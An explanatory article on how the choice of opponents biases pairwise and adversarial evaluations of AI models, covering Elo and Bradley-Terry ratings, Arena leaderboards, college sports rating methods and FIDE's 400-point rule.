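# Opponent selection bias in pairwise and adversarial evaluations of AI models

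## Pairwise evaluation and who chooses the opponent

Pairwise evaluation scores AI models by comparing two at a time and recording which one wins. It suits tasks with no answer key, such as writing or open conversation, because a judge who can't give one reply a fixed grade can still say which of two is better. The best-known example is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public leaderboard based on blind human votes between two models. Other evaluations set models against each other in strategy games or debates, or set attackers against a model to measure how often the attacks succeed. In all of these evaluations, a model's score depends partly on the opponents it faced.

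A model of strength 1500 on the Elo scale wins about 76% of its comparisons if it meets only opponents of strength 1300. A better model, of strength 1600, wins about 36% if it meets only opponents of strength 1700. Ranking the two by win rate (the share of its comparisons that a model wins, counting a tie as half) puts the weaker model first, even though the stronger one would win about 64% of the time if they met. More comparisons won't correct the ranking, because the win rates will only settle closer to 76% and 36%.

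*Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which two language models play a strategy game with hidden information, ranks models on its leaderboard by points per match, regardless of which opponents they played. Its models played between 3 and 15 matches each, and the pairings did not form a balanced round robin, so the benchmark also includes a second ranking that adjusts for the opponent. Even in that ranking, the margins of error of the top three models overlapped, so the adjustment did not make up for the small number of matches.

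### From results to ratings

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised his rating for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. It starts from an expected score. If a model has rating A and its opponent has rating B, the model's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

The expected score, E, is 0.5 for equal ratings, 0.64 for a lead of 100 points and 0.76 for a lead of 200. CHANCE's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* gives odds of 10 to 1 for a lead of 400 points. E is not strictly a chance of winning, because it also accounts for draws. An E of 0.75 can mean three wins and a loss in four games, or two wins and two draws.

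After the game the rating moves by the gap between the result and the expectation:

new rating = A + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. With K at 32, the 1500 model gains 7.7 points when it beats a 1300 opponent and drops 24.3 when it loses. The 1600 model gains 20.5 for beating a 1700 opponent and drops 11.5 for losing. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Since the 1500 model wins 76% of the time, its small gains and large losses cancel out on average, and so do the 1600 model's large gains and small losses. In *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, Bodwin and Zhang (2022) make it a fairness axiom for any rating system that when two correctly rated players meet, neither should expect to gain.

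The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each competitor a single strength and uses the same curve on a different scale. A competitor of strength a beats one of strength b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A 400-point Elo lead corresponds to about 2.3 of these units. Only differences in strength matter, so adding the same number to every strength changes nothing, and the analyst has to choose a zero point.

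An Elo system processes one game at a time, adjusting the two models' ratings after each. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) describes updates of this type as gradient-like, meaning that each is a small step towards ratings that would have predicted the latest result better. A Bradley-Terry fit instead uses all the games together to find the strengths that make the whole record most likely. At the solution, each model's total wins equal the number predicted by the fitted strengths against the opponents it actually met, which is how the fit allows for an easy or hard schedule.

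The order of games affects Elo ratings but not Bradley-Terry ratings. Suppose two models start at 1500 and play each other twice, winning one game each, with K at 32. After the first game, the winner has 1516 points and the loser has 1484. The first winner is now the favourite, so it loses 17.5 points when it is beaten in the second game. It ends at about 1498.5 and its rival at 1501.5, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit rates them equally. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, chose Bradley-Terry over game-by-game Elo for this reason.

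### How an Arena battle works

In Arena's battle mode, the platform chooses which two models a visitor compares. The visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then shows the names and draws new models for the next reply (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the platform's methods, a visitor who can't decide may keep chatting or press "tie" or "both are bad", and a keyword filter removes conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker. Visitors can also choose two named models and compare them side by side, but Arena excludes those votes from the public rankings, according to its *FAQ*.

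Arena used Elo ratings from its launch in 2023 until December of that year, when LMSYS, the group behind it, announced a move to Bradley-Terry in a blog post, *Chatbot Arena*. The game-by-game ratings had varied a good deal, and LMSYS had been steadying them by rerunning Elo on 1,000 shuffled orders of the vote history. Updating after each game suits chess because players improve and decline, and because the calculation can run in many places at once. Arena holds every vote centrally, and most of its models don't change after release. Hosted models can change without notice, so LMSYS began to list dated versions separately. The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings, but Bradley-Terry improved the margins of error, which had been too wide under the shuffling method.

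The platform is now far larger than when Chiang and colleagues worked with about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes and 427 models for its text leaderboard of 22 November. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that the company's paid evaluation service for AI labs and other businesses had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

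Two Google models led that November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520. A seven-point lead means an expected score of 51%. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives margins of plus or minus 10 points for Carbon, on 4,262 votes, and plus or minus 5 for Argon, on 27,193. The two ranges overlap between 1,517 and 1,525, and the seven-point gap is too small for these votes to settle which model is ahead. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread, the best and worst places a model could hold given all the models' margins. On IT之家's figures, Carbon could be anywhere from first to third. Narrower leaderboards are much less certain. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the leading model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29 on an October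 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics ranking.

This kind of margin of error estimates how far a score might move if the same process ran again with new voters and prompts. It doesn't account for how the score would change with different opponents, so a rating can have a tiny margin and still be wrong for a particular purpose.

### Who does the choosing

An algorithm chooses most of the opponents on Arena. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes public models as typically having an equal chance of selection, with adjustments. Developers also have some influence, since they decide which models to enter and may test several unreleased variants before publishing one. In a red-team test, where people or programs try to make a model do what it should refuse, the organisers decide how skilled and persistent the opponent is. In debate evaluations, where two models argue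 opposite sides before a judge, the experimenter or, under some rules, a debater chooses the rival.

In games, players often choose their own opponents. Bodwin and Zhang describe two common ways this happens. Players may pick from an online list of open challenges, or they may be matched at random but allowed to quit without penalty after seeing the opponent's rating. Bodwin and Zhang call the strategic use of this freedom "opponent selection". Players can benefit from it under Elo because the fairness axiom covers only players whose ratings are already correct. Suppose a player's true strength is 1600 but their current rating is 1500. With K at 32, they can expect to gain 4.6 points from a game against a correctly rated 1550 opponent, but only 2.9 against a 1300 opponent. The expected gain is greatest when the opponent's rating is halfway between the player's current and true ratings. A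 player who feels overrated does better to seek opponents far from that midpoint, where the expected loss is small. Someone who switches between these two strategies as their form varies will have a higher average rating than their play deserves.

That trick depends on a running rating that lags behind true skill. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model to the whole record, so it has no such rating to exploit, but other forms of the problem remain. The broader term *opponent selection bias* means error in a measure of skill that arises because someone chose the opponents, or the games that count, in a way that was not neutral.

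Choosing the opponents and choosing which games count distort an evaluation in different ways. If an organiser gives a model weak opponents but records every result, the record against each opponent is still accurate, and an analyst who can work out the opponents' strength can adjust for it. Dropping results makes the record itself inaccurate. For example, if a model plays 100 games against an equal opponent and wins 50, but its developer reports all the wins and only 20 of the losses, the reported win rate is 71%, which on the Elo scale looks like a lead of about 160 points. Adjusting for the opponent's strength can't remove this error. Arena's exclusion of side-by-side votes also affects which results count, but it is protective because the rule applies to every model and doesn't depend on who won.

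### What the score is meant to estimate

A score can be biased only relative to a *target quantity*, the exact thing it is meant to estimate, such as average performance against a stated mix of opponents. The 76% in the opening example is a good estimate of how often the 1500 model beats opponents rated 1300. But against a field of half 1300s and half 1700s, that model would win 50% of the time and the 1600 model about 60%. If the target is performance against that field, the 1500 model's record is 26 points too high and the 1600 model's is about 24 points too low.

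If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the choice of opponent can change the gap between two models' win rates but not their order, because the stronger model has the better chance against every opponent. If it doesn't hold, the order can change too, and each order is correct for the mix of opponents that produced it. For example, if model X beats opponent C 80% of the time and opponent D 40%, while model Y beats them 60% and 55% of the time, X leads by 60% to 57.5% in an even mix of C and D. If three quarters of the games are against D, Y leads by about 56% to 50%.

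Sargent and colleagues make the same point about fitted ratings. When human preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, an unadjusted fit gives more weight to pairs that met more often, so two platforms with identical voters but different ways of drawing pairs can produce different rankings, however many votes they collect. There is some evidence that such problems occur in practice. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* cites a 2018 analysis in which the Bradley-Terry model was a poor fit for matches among about 200 chess programs. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a University of Michigan comparison of rating systems on withheld data, in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Uneven numbers could make a newer model look stronger than it was. If a single strength per model determined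 the odds in every vote, unequal counts should mostly widen the margins of error, so the finding suggests either that the votes didn't fit the Bradley-Terry model or that some models had too few votes.

In Arena's method, Chiang and colleagues aim by default at a uniform distribution over pairs, reweighting the votes so that every possible pair counts equally. Sargent and colleagues define their main target in the same way. Equal weighting is clear and easy to defend as neutral, but it is still a choice. The 427 models on the November leaderboard make 90,951 possible pairs, and equal weighting would count a new model's results against LLaMA 13B, from 2023, as heavily as its results against its closest current rival. A company deciding between two leading models has little use for the results against LLaMA 13B.

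Anyone who objects to the choice of opponents therefore has to say whether the score is wrong, in which direction, and for which target. LMSYS faced a small version of this problem in 2023, when its ratings put the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version, which had replaced it, at 1152. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: the site's users had changed over the summer, the March version had never been compared with the models that arrived after July, or people simply preferred it. Only the second explanation is about opponents. LMSYS put the March version back online, compared it with newer models and the June version, and found after about 1,000 new votes that it was still performing well.

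## Strength of schedule and how ratings correct for it

Like a large AI leaderboard, college football in the United States has many competitors and few meetings between them. *Colley's Bias Free College Football Ranking Method* counts 117 teams in the top division, each playing about 11 games a season. For every team to play every other once would take 6,786 games, roughly ten times the actual number. Some teams therefore face much harder opponents than others, so their win rates aren't comparable. *Strength of schedule* is the overall strength of a competitor's opponents, and sports statisticians have devised several ways to correct for it.

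### The Ratings Percentage Index

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs most American college championships, first used the Ratings Percentage Index (RPI) in 1981 to help choose the teams for its men's basketball tournament. Brown (1999), in *Dissecting the rating-percentage index*, sets out its three parts:

RPI = 0.25 × own win rate + 0.50 × opponents' win rate + 0.25 × opponents' opponents' win rate

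The opponents' win rate leaves out their games against the team in question, so winning doesn't lower a team's own schedule rating. The last part distinguishes opponents who built their records against strong teams from those who built the same records against weak ones. The NCAA once used weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, but found that weighting the last part so heavily gave a false picture of some teams, depending on the strength of their conference (the league in which a team plays many of its games). Most selection committees treated the index as one piece of evidence among several. But in 1981 the basketball committee proposed using the index alone to decide which conferences got automatic places (The NCAA News, *Change recommended in automatic qualification*, 1981).

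The weights don't come from any model of how teams win games. A team's own record can move its index more than its schedule can, even though three quarters of the formula concerns the schedule. This is because opponents' records, once averaged, differ much less from team to team than the teams' own records do. KenPom, a college basketball statistics site, compared the best and worst values over the 2001 to 2003 seasons and found that a team's own win rate could move its index by about 0.22, and its schedule by about 0.16.

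A more serious flaw is that a win can lower a team's rating. Each part of the RPI is an average over games, so the index is roughly an average of one score per game. A win scores 0.25, plus half the opponent's win rate in its other games, plus a quarter of the win rate of that opponent's opponents. If a team with an index of 0.58 beats an opponent that has won 20% of its other games, all against average teams, the game scores 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.125 = 0.475 and lowers the index. Beating any such opponent with a record below 41% would also lower this team's index. A loss to an opponent that wins 90% of its other games scores 0.575 and leaves the index almost unchanged.

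KenPom found this pattern in the results of Gonzaga, a university team that finished a season 43rd in the index. Without its win over Long Beach State, ranked 308th, Gonzaga would have been 38th. Removing its loss to Kentucky, ranked first, would have made no difference. KenPom wasn't very concerned, reasoning that a team that arranges an almost certain win shouldn't expect much credit for it. Teams ranked 40th to 60th had won 91% of their games against opponents ranked 201st or lower, and 80% against opponents ranked 101st to 200th. The argument is reasonable for deciding which teams deserve a place in a tournament but poor for measuring skill, because beating a weak team is no evidence that the winner is worse than it seemed.

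The index also judges opponents by their records when it should measure how good they are. *NCAA Power Index (NPI) Overview*, a presentation to NCAA members by Kirsch and Kapsalis, gives the example of two colleges, Ithaca and SUNY Delhi. Ithaca ranked 214 places higher, but a game against Delhi did more for a team's strength of schedule because Delhi had the better win rate. The newer NPI instead averages the opponents' own NPI values. Once a team has a set minimum number of wins, it also leaves out any win that would lower the team's NPI. The minimum for men's ice hockey in 2025–26 is 12, according to the NCAA's *Division I Men's Ice Hockey Institutes NPI for Championship Selections* (2025).

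Leaving out those wins keeps a win from lowering a team's rating, but it also discards results based on their outcomes. The new index makes a modest difference in practice. Kirsch and Kapsalis found that it matched 89% of the 1,494 selections that Division II committees had made over four seasons.

### Massey's and Colley's ratings

When a team's rating depends on its opponents' ratings, and theirs depend on their own opponents', the natural solution is to calculate all the ratings at once. Massey (1997) did this with margins of victory in an undergraduate thesis, *Statistical Models Applied to the Rating of Sports Teams*. Massey assumed that the expected margin in a game is the difference between the two teams' ratings, and chose the ratings that minimize the sum of the squared differences between actual and expected margins. Each team's rating then equals its average margin plus the average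 rating of its opponents.

One of Massey's examples has four invented teams and five games. The best team won its two games by 4 points and 2 points, an average of 3. Its opponents' ratings are −2.5 and 1.25, an average of −0.625, so its rating is 3 − 0.625 = 2.375. It never played the team rated −1.125, but the ratings predict that it would win by 3.5 points. Predictions like this work only if some chain of opponents links the two teams. Kaiser and Serlin, in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons*, proved how much data a least-squares solution of this kind needs, and showed that one can exist even when many pairs have never met.

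Ratings based on margins reward a team for running up the score against a weak opponent. Massey therefore described a variant that counts every win as a win by one point. Colley also used only wins and losses, but started from a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

r = (1 + wins) / (2 + games)

A team that hasn't played has a rating of 1/2. One win takes it to 2/3 and one loss to 1/3, where a raw win rate would jump to 100% or 0%. To bring in the schedule, Colley rewrote the number of wins as (wins − losses)/2 + games/2. The second term is the same as adding 1/2 for each opponent, which is right only if every opponent is average. Colley replaced each 1/2 with the opponent's actual rating:

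r = [1 + (wins − losses)/2 + sum of opponents' r] / (2 + games)

An opponent that a team has met twice counts twice in the sum. Suppose two teams have played one game, against each other. Laplace's formula gives the winner 0.667, but it beat a team with a losing record, so the first correction cuts its rating to 0.611. The loser's rating has meanwhile risen, so the next correction lifts the winner to 0.630. The corrections shrink until the winner settles at 0.625 and the loser at 0.375. For a full season, a computer finds the final ratings directly by solving a system of equations, one per team. The ratings always average 1/2.

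Colley used "bias free" to mean that his method favors no conference, region or famous name, not that its ratings are statistically unbiased. Squared2020's *Statistics of Colley's Ranking Methodology* (2017) objects that the ratings can fall below zero or rise above one, which a probability cannot do. This can happen with just four teams. If A always beats B, B always beats C, C always beats D and no other pairs meet, the ratings approach 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25 as the number of games grows.

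Like the RPI, Massey's and Colley's methods can lower a competitor's rating after a win. In Colley's method, this happens if the loser was rated more than half a point below the winner. In Massey's, it happens if the margin is smaller than the ratings predicted, which Massey called unfair. In both methods, the expected result rises linearly with the rating gap, so it can exceed the result of any possible win. In the Bradley-Terry model, the expected result approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a win always beats expectations, if only slightly. Adding a win to a Bradley-Terry fit therefore can't move the winner down relative to anyone.

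### One schedule, three orders

Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, play 60 games. A beats B by 13 games to 7, A beats D by 18 to 2, and C beats D by 16 to 4. The other three pairs never meet.

By win rate, C is first with 80%, ahead of A with 77.5%. But C has played only D, the weakest of the four, while B's 35% comes entirely from games against A. Colley's formula gives one equation per model, with a small letter for each rating:

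42a = 12 + 20b + 20d

22b = −2 + 20a

22c = 7 + 20d

42d = −13 + 20a + 20c

The Bradley-Terry fit can be calculated by hand here because the three pairings form a chain with no loops, so the fit can match each pair's record exactly. On the Elo scale, the gap between two models that have met is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of wins divided by losses. A is therefore 382 points above D, C is 241 points above D, and B is 108 points below A.

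| Model | Record | Win rate | Colley | Bradley-Terry, points above D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31–9 | 77.5% (2nd) | 0.656 (1st) | 382 (1st) |
| B | 7–13 | 35% (3rd) | 0.506 (3rd) | 274 (2nd) |
| C | 16–4 | 80% (1st) | 0.566 (2nd) | 241 (3rd) |
| D | 6–34 | 15% (4th) | 0.272 (4th) | 0 (4th) |

Both corrections move A above C, but they rank B and C in opposite orders. Colley's formula in effect measures gaps in percentage points. C did 10 points worse than A against D, and B fell 15 points short of an even record against A, so B looks further behind A. The Bradley-Terry model measures gaps in odds. A's odds against D were 9 to 1 and C's were 4 to 1, a ratio of 2.25, while A's odds against B were 13 to 7, or about 1.86, so C looks further behind. Even with more games at the same win rates, Colley's formula would still rate C about 0.05 higher than B, and the Bradley-Terry fit would still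 predict that B beats C 55% of the time. At most one order can be right, and we would need the true shape of the curve, or games between B and C, to tell which.

These 60 games can't show whether B or C is stronger. The fitted ratings put B 33 points ahead, with a 95% margin of error of about 350 points either way. The margin is this wide because the comparison depends on a chain of three results, and an error in any of them affects it. If B and C had played each other 20 times and split the games evenly, the margin would have been about 150 points.

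### Why a correct model makes the pairings harmless

Massey proved that least-squares ratings are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, if the expected margin is the difference between two teams' ratings. The proof takes the list of games as given, and it holds for a lopsided schedule as well as a balanced one, provided a chain of opponents links all the teams. A lopsided schedule only makes the ratings less precise.

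A similar result holds for the Bradley-Terry model with large numbers of games, and it holds even when the organiser chooses pairs as the results come in. The probability of a whole record is a product with two factors for each game:

(chance of choosing this pair, given the record so far) × (chance of this result, given the pair and their strengths)

If the organiser chooses pairs using only the record, the first factor doesn't depend on the unknown strengths, so leaving it out doesn't change which strengths make the record most likely. A Bradley-Terry fit uses only the second factor, which means it conditions on who met whom.

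The second factor also explains why the fit approaches the truth. At the true strengths, the gap between a result and its expected score averages zero in every game, whichever pair the organiser has picked. Over many games these gaps largely cancel, and the strengths that best fit the record move towards the true ones. A lopsided schedule therefore costs precision but doesn't bias a large-sample fit, as long as five premises hold:

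1. The win-probability curve is right. In the four-model example, B's place relative to C depended entirely on the curve. If the true curve is flatter or steeper than the fitted one in lopsided games, a model's rating will depend on how many such games it plays.

2. One strength per competitor is enough. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out how much this simplifies. Four competitors have six separate head-to-head probabilities, and the model has to produce all six from three differences in strength. It follows that if A is at least even against B, and B is at least even against C, then A must do at least as well against C as in the closer of those two match-ups, and in fact at least as well as in the more one-sided one. No set of strengths can describe rock, paper and scissors.

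3. Every result counts, or at least any missing games are missing for reasons unrelated to who won.

4. The comparison graph is connected and strengths hold steady. The comparison graph is the network whose points are competitors and whose links are the pairs that have met. Massey's example of a broken one is Major League Baseball before teams from the American and National leagues began to meet in the regular season, when those games gave no basis for comparing the leagues. The Bradley-Terry model needs slightly more than a connected graph. If one group of competitors has won every game against the rest, the best-fitting gap between the groups is infinite. Strengths must also stay the same, or games from different months will measure different things.

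5. Pairings depend only on recorded information. Whoever chooses the pair may look at anything in the record, but can't use private clues about how the game will go.

The last premise allows opponents to be chosen based on earlier results. Suppose a model of strength 1500 meets a 1300 opponent after every loss and a 1700 opponent after every win. It ends up playing each opponent half the time, and its win rate approaches 50%. But its chance of beating each opponent is the same as under any other schedule, so a Bradley-Terry fit to a long record will place it 200 points above the weaker opponent and 200 below the stronger one. With only a few games, choosing opponents based on results can still bias the estimates.

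Suppose that two models are equally good overall, but one wins 70% of their comparisons on coding prompts and the other wins 70% on essays, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. An organiser who reads each prompt before choosing the models gives this pair only coding prompts. The coding specialist then wins 70% of the recorded comparisons and appears to lead by 147 points. Collecting more votes in the same way won't correct the error. The second factor in the product is wrong because the organiser's choice helps predict the result even when the two strengths are known. An analyst can correct for this by estimating a separate strength for each type of prompt, but only if the record includes the type, and can't detect the problem from the votes alone.

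Fang and colleagues state the usual assumption more strictly, requiring that the choice of pairs not depend on the competitors' strengths. A plain Bradley-Terry fit can tolerate some dependence. If an organiser pairs two models because both are known to be strong, that doesn't change either model's chance of winning. The fit loses some information by ignoring what the pairings reveal about strength, but this shouldn't bias it towards either model. Bias arises when the organiser chooses pairs using information about the particular game beyond the models' strengths.

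### The correction applied to language models

*Age of LLM*, the strategy-game benchmark, is a small AI evaluation that corrects for strength of schedule. Its 15 models make 105 possible pairs but played only 54 matches, so at least 51 pairs never met. The author chose the pairings to cover models of different strengths. On the leaderboard, a win is worth 3 points and a draw 1.

The Bradley-Terry fit put the models in almost the same order as points per match did, and the two orders had a correlation of about 0.99. The same three models took the top places each time (GPT-5.5, Gemini Flash 3.5 and MiniMax M3), and the same two, Grok 4.3 and Kimi 2.6, came last. The paper has no table of the fitted strengths, but with 15 models, a correlation that high allows only two to four swaps between neighbours, or a similarly small reordering.

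Even those few differences don't necessarily come from the opponents. A model that accepts an ultimatum loses the match but gets half a point. Kimi K2.7 Code won one match in five and MiMo 2.5 Pro won two in nine, yet Kimi K2.7 Code is higher on the leaderboard because it once got that half point.

The paper warns against taking the close agreement as a sign that the schedule hardly mattered, because both rankings come from the same sparse results and would agree "almost by construction". That claim is too strong as a general rule, since the four-model schedule above produced quite different orders from a single record, but it holds at both ends of this leaderboard. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, while Grok 4.3 and Kimi 2.6 won none of theirs. A plain Bradley-Terry fit pushes an unbeaten model's strength towards infinity and a winless model's towards minus infinity, however good or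 bad their opponents were. The correction therefore could not adjust for opponents at three of the five places where the rankings are known to agree.

In the middle of the table, the correction is based on very little data. Claude Fable 5 is fourth on the leaderboard after three matches, just ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which played 15. The author recommends at least 20 matches per pair, with the two models swapping sides. Doing this for all 105 pairs would take 2,100 matches, about 39 times as many as the benchmark had, and each match costs money to run.

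More matches would help only if the premises hold, and two of them are doubtful. The author changed the rules while collecting the results. In 18 of the 54 matches, a model's base could take twice as much damage as in the rest, which made conquest by tanks harder, so a model's strength may not have been the same throughout. The author also concedes that selection in which matches stayed in the data can't be completely ruled out. The choice of pairings is a smaller worry, because matching models by their general standard is harmless unless the author also had some idea of how a particular match would go.

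The calculation that corrects for schedule is the same for language models as for football teams, and anyone with the full list of results can run it with little computation. Evaluators whose models faced uneven opponents therefore have little excuse for publishing only win rates. Whether the corrected ratings deserve more trust depends on the method's assumptions, and there are many reasons to doubt those assumptions in AI evaluations.

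## When mismatched games give free rating points

The correction for schedule depends on the win-probability curve, which is hardest to get right when one side is much stronger. Under Elo, a player's average gain from a game is

K × (true expected score − expected score in the formula)

Suppose the formula predicts that a favourite will score 92%, but the favourite actually scores 97%. With K at 10, the favourite gains half a point per game on average, so a player who seeks out weak opponents gains rating without getting any better. If the formula overestimates how well favourites score, a player who seeks out weak opponents loses points.

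Elo normally limits such gains because a player's expected score rises with their rating, and the gains stop once the expected score matches the actual one. A ceiling on the expected score removes this limit. The expected score stays at 92% however high the rating climbs, so the player keeps gaining points for as long as they can find weak opponents and keep beating them.

### The 400-point rule in chess

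FIDE, the international chess federation, used a ceiling of this kind. Its rules counted any rating gap above 400 points as 400, which gave the favourite an expected score of 92%. A grandmaster with a K-factor of 10 therefore gained at least 0.8 points for every win, even against a beginner.

In *The Elo rating system* (2011), Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE, tested the table on 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010. Favourites who were 700 to 900 points ahead scored 98% to 100%, and could expect to gain 5 to 10 points from every ten such games. In closer games, favourites scored less than the table predicts. Those with a 240-point lead scored about 76% instead of 80%, so their lead was worth only about 200 points. The results fitted the logistic curve well when Sonas shrank every gap by a sixth and dropped the 400-point rule, so the curve had the right shape but the ratings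 were too spread out.

Later figures show that the rule's value depended on who was playing. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2023) sorted games with rating gaps of at least 412 points, where the rule makes a difference, by both players' ratings. Sonas's (2024) final report of the same name followed the strongest players over time. ChessBase's *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* gives a similar figure for club players, based on 22,150 games. The last column below shows the favourite's average rating gain or loss with an expected score of 92% and a K of 10.

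| Favourite's rating | Opponent's rating | Years | Favourite's score | Points per ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2200–2399 | 1400–1599 | 2010–11 | 97.6% | +5.6 |
| 2200–2399 | 1800–1999 | 2010–11 | 91.6% | −0.4 |
| 2400–2799 | at least 412 lower | 2010–11 | over 95% | over +3 |
| 2400–2799 | at least 412 lower | 2016–17 | 94.2% | +2.2 |
| 2400–2799 | at least 412 lower | 2022–23 | 92.1% | +0.1 |
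| 1900–1999 | 1400–1499 | 2017–19 | 86.6% | −5.4 |

Strong players could exploit the rule in 2010, but by 2022 most of them could not. Sonas blames the change mainly on the formula for first ratings, which placed many new players too low. These players then took points from established opponents, who took points from others, and the rating list stretched downwards. By 2023, favourites with a 200-point lead scored 68% against an expected 76%. For most players, the cap now limited the losses caused by expected scores that were too high.

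FIDE has changed the rule repeatedly. In 2019 rumours spread that the Czech grandmaster Igor Rausis had used it to climb from about 2500 to almost 2700 in six years. Rausis turned out to have been cheating with a chess engine, but from January 2022 FIDE let players benefit from the cap only once per tournament. Smerdon (2023), in *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system*, estimated that this change lowered the ratings of about 24,000 players by an average of 3.2 points and discouraged professionals from entering open tournaments, where they meet many weaker players. In March 2024 FIDE restored the cap for every game and raised the ratings of players below 2000 to narrow the range of ratings.

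### Nakamura's eleven wins

In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, entered the Louisiana and Iowa state championships. According to Chess.com's *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), Nakamura won all 11 rated games, against players rated 2250 or lower. Each win was worth 0.8 points, so Nakamura gained about nine points and reached 2816, equal to a peak set ten years earlier. Nakamura entered to help reach the 40 games needed to qualify on rating for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, and not to gain rating points.

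FIDE responded within weeks. From 1 October, it used the full rating gap to calculate rating changes for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters, and kept the cap for everyone else. Under the new rule, a favourite more than 735 points ahead gains nothing for a win and loses 5 points for a draw or 10 for a defeat.

Sonas had data on games much like Nakamura's. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 96.5% in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000. In Friedel (2025), *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, Sonas considered a grandmaster who played 13 such games and made a typical score of 12.5. The grandmaster would gain 5 rating points under the cap, where the expected score is about 12, but lose 5 without it, where the expected score is 13.

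On those figures, a player of this class would gain about 5 points on average from 11 games under the cap. Nakamura gained almost 4 more because he won every game. The bias in September was therefore closer to 5 points than 9, which is a tiny difference in skill. It would become a problem if repeated, since 100 such games would add about 45 points.

Sonas objected most to the jump at 2650, where a player just below the line gains 5 points from the typical result and a player just above it loses 5. A cap at 500 or 600 points, with expected scores of 96% or 98%, would probably have matched real results better, though Sonas didn't have "a big problem" with what FIDE did. Over the 13 games, a 500-point cap would leave the grandmaster's rating almost unchanged, and a 600-point cap would lower it by about 2 points. The 199 games don't show which cap is better, because their margin of error is up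 to 2.6 percentage points either way, but they are evidence against expected scores of both 92% and 100%.

The grandmaster David Howell, whose rating of 2668 was above the 2650 threshold, called the change "short-sighted and flawed". In *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), Howell argues that farming, the deliberate collection of points from weak opponents, was never a big issue. He says the new rule would hurt players who make a living from open tournaments, who would either lose points or stay away. He preferred a minimum average rating for opponents, applied only to Candidates qualification.

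Emil Sutovsky, FIDE's chief executive, replied that at least five other players above 2650 had regularly played strings of very weak opponents in 2024 and 2025. He defended the cut-off, saying that players above it rarely face such opponents, while those between 2500 and 2650 mostly play in large open events and needed protection. FIDE said that ratings at the top should reflect results against "a pool of statistically equal opponents".

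Another grandmaster, Bartlomiej Macieja, pointed out that this was the rule's fourth wording in four years, and that the Elo formula is known to underestimate the weaker player when the rating gap is very large. According to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*, Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations but said none were necessary.

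The change makes sense as a deterrent, since top players no longer have anything to gain from weak opponents. But it is no more accurate than the old rule, because it replaces an error in the favourite's favour with one of about the same size against the favourite. It also applies only to the favourite. The weaker player is below 2650, so the cap still sets that player's expected score at 8%, compared with 3.5% on Sonas's figures. Howell's proposal dealt more directly with the incentive to play weak opponents. FIDE has since removed that incentive altogether by dropping the rating place from qualification for the 2028 Candidates.

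### Does the curve fit language models?

Arena has no cap on expected scores, and developers can't choose which rivals their models face in a vote, so nobody could gain rating points there the way Nakamura did in September. But a Bradley-Terry fit also assumes a curve relating rating gaps to win probabilities, and careless votes can make the observed win rates depart from it.

Suppose one vote in ten is a coin toss. A model 600 points stronger than its opponent should score 96.9%, but it scores only 92.2%, which corresponds to a lead of 430 points. A 100-point lead shrinks much less, to about 90. Now take two equally strong models, each 600 points above an old model. One plays only the old model, so its fitted rating is 430 points above the old model's. The other is linked to the old model by a chain of opponents, each 100 points weaker than the last, and the six steps of about 90 points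 add up to nearly 540. The model that played only the weak opponent is therefore rated more than 100 points below its equal. The cap in chess had the opposite effect, favoring players who faced much weaker opponents.

Ties can flatten the curve in the same way, because Arena's method counts a tie as half a win for each model. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to grade the prompts in 3,000 Arena battles. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, presumably because almost any model can answer an easy prompt and an objective prompt has one right answer. If a fifth of all prompts were so easy that every pair tied, a perfect model would score at most 90% against the worst one, equivalent to a lead of 382 points. These ties are valid results, so if the target is performance on the prompts people actually send, the 90% is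 correct and the logistic curve is wrong to keep rising toward 100%.

There is good evidence that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit exactly. If it did, extra predictors shouldn't improve on it. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* found that they did in all eight of its datasets, including 1.49 million Arena battles between 129 models (p = 0.001). The misfit seems to have little effect on predictions of a typical vote, however, and with so many votes, a test can detect a misfit that small. On a measure of prediction error where a coin toss scores 0.693, Elo scored 0.661 on the Arena data, and a system that tracked every pair's own win rate scored 0.662.

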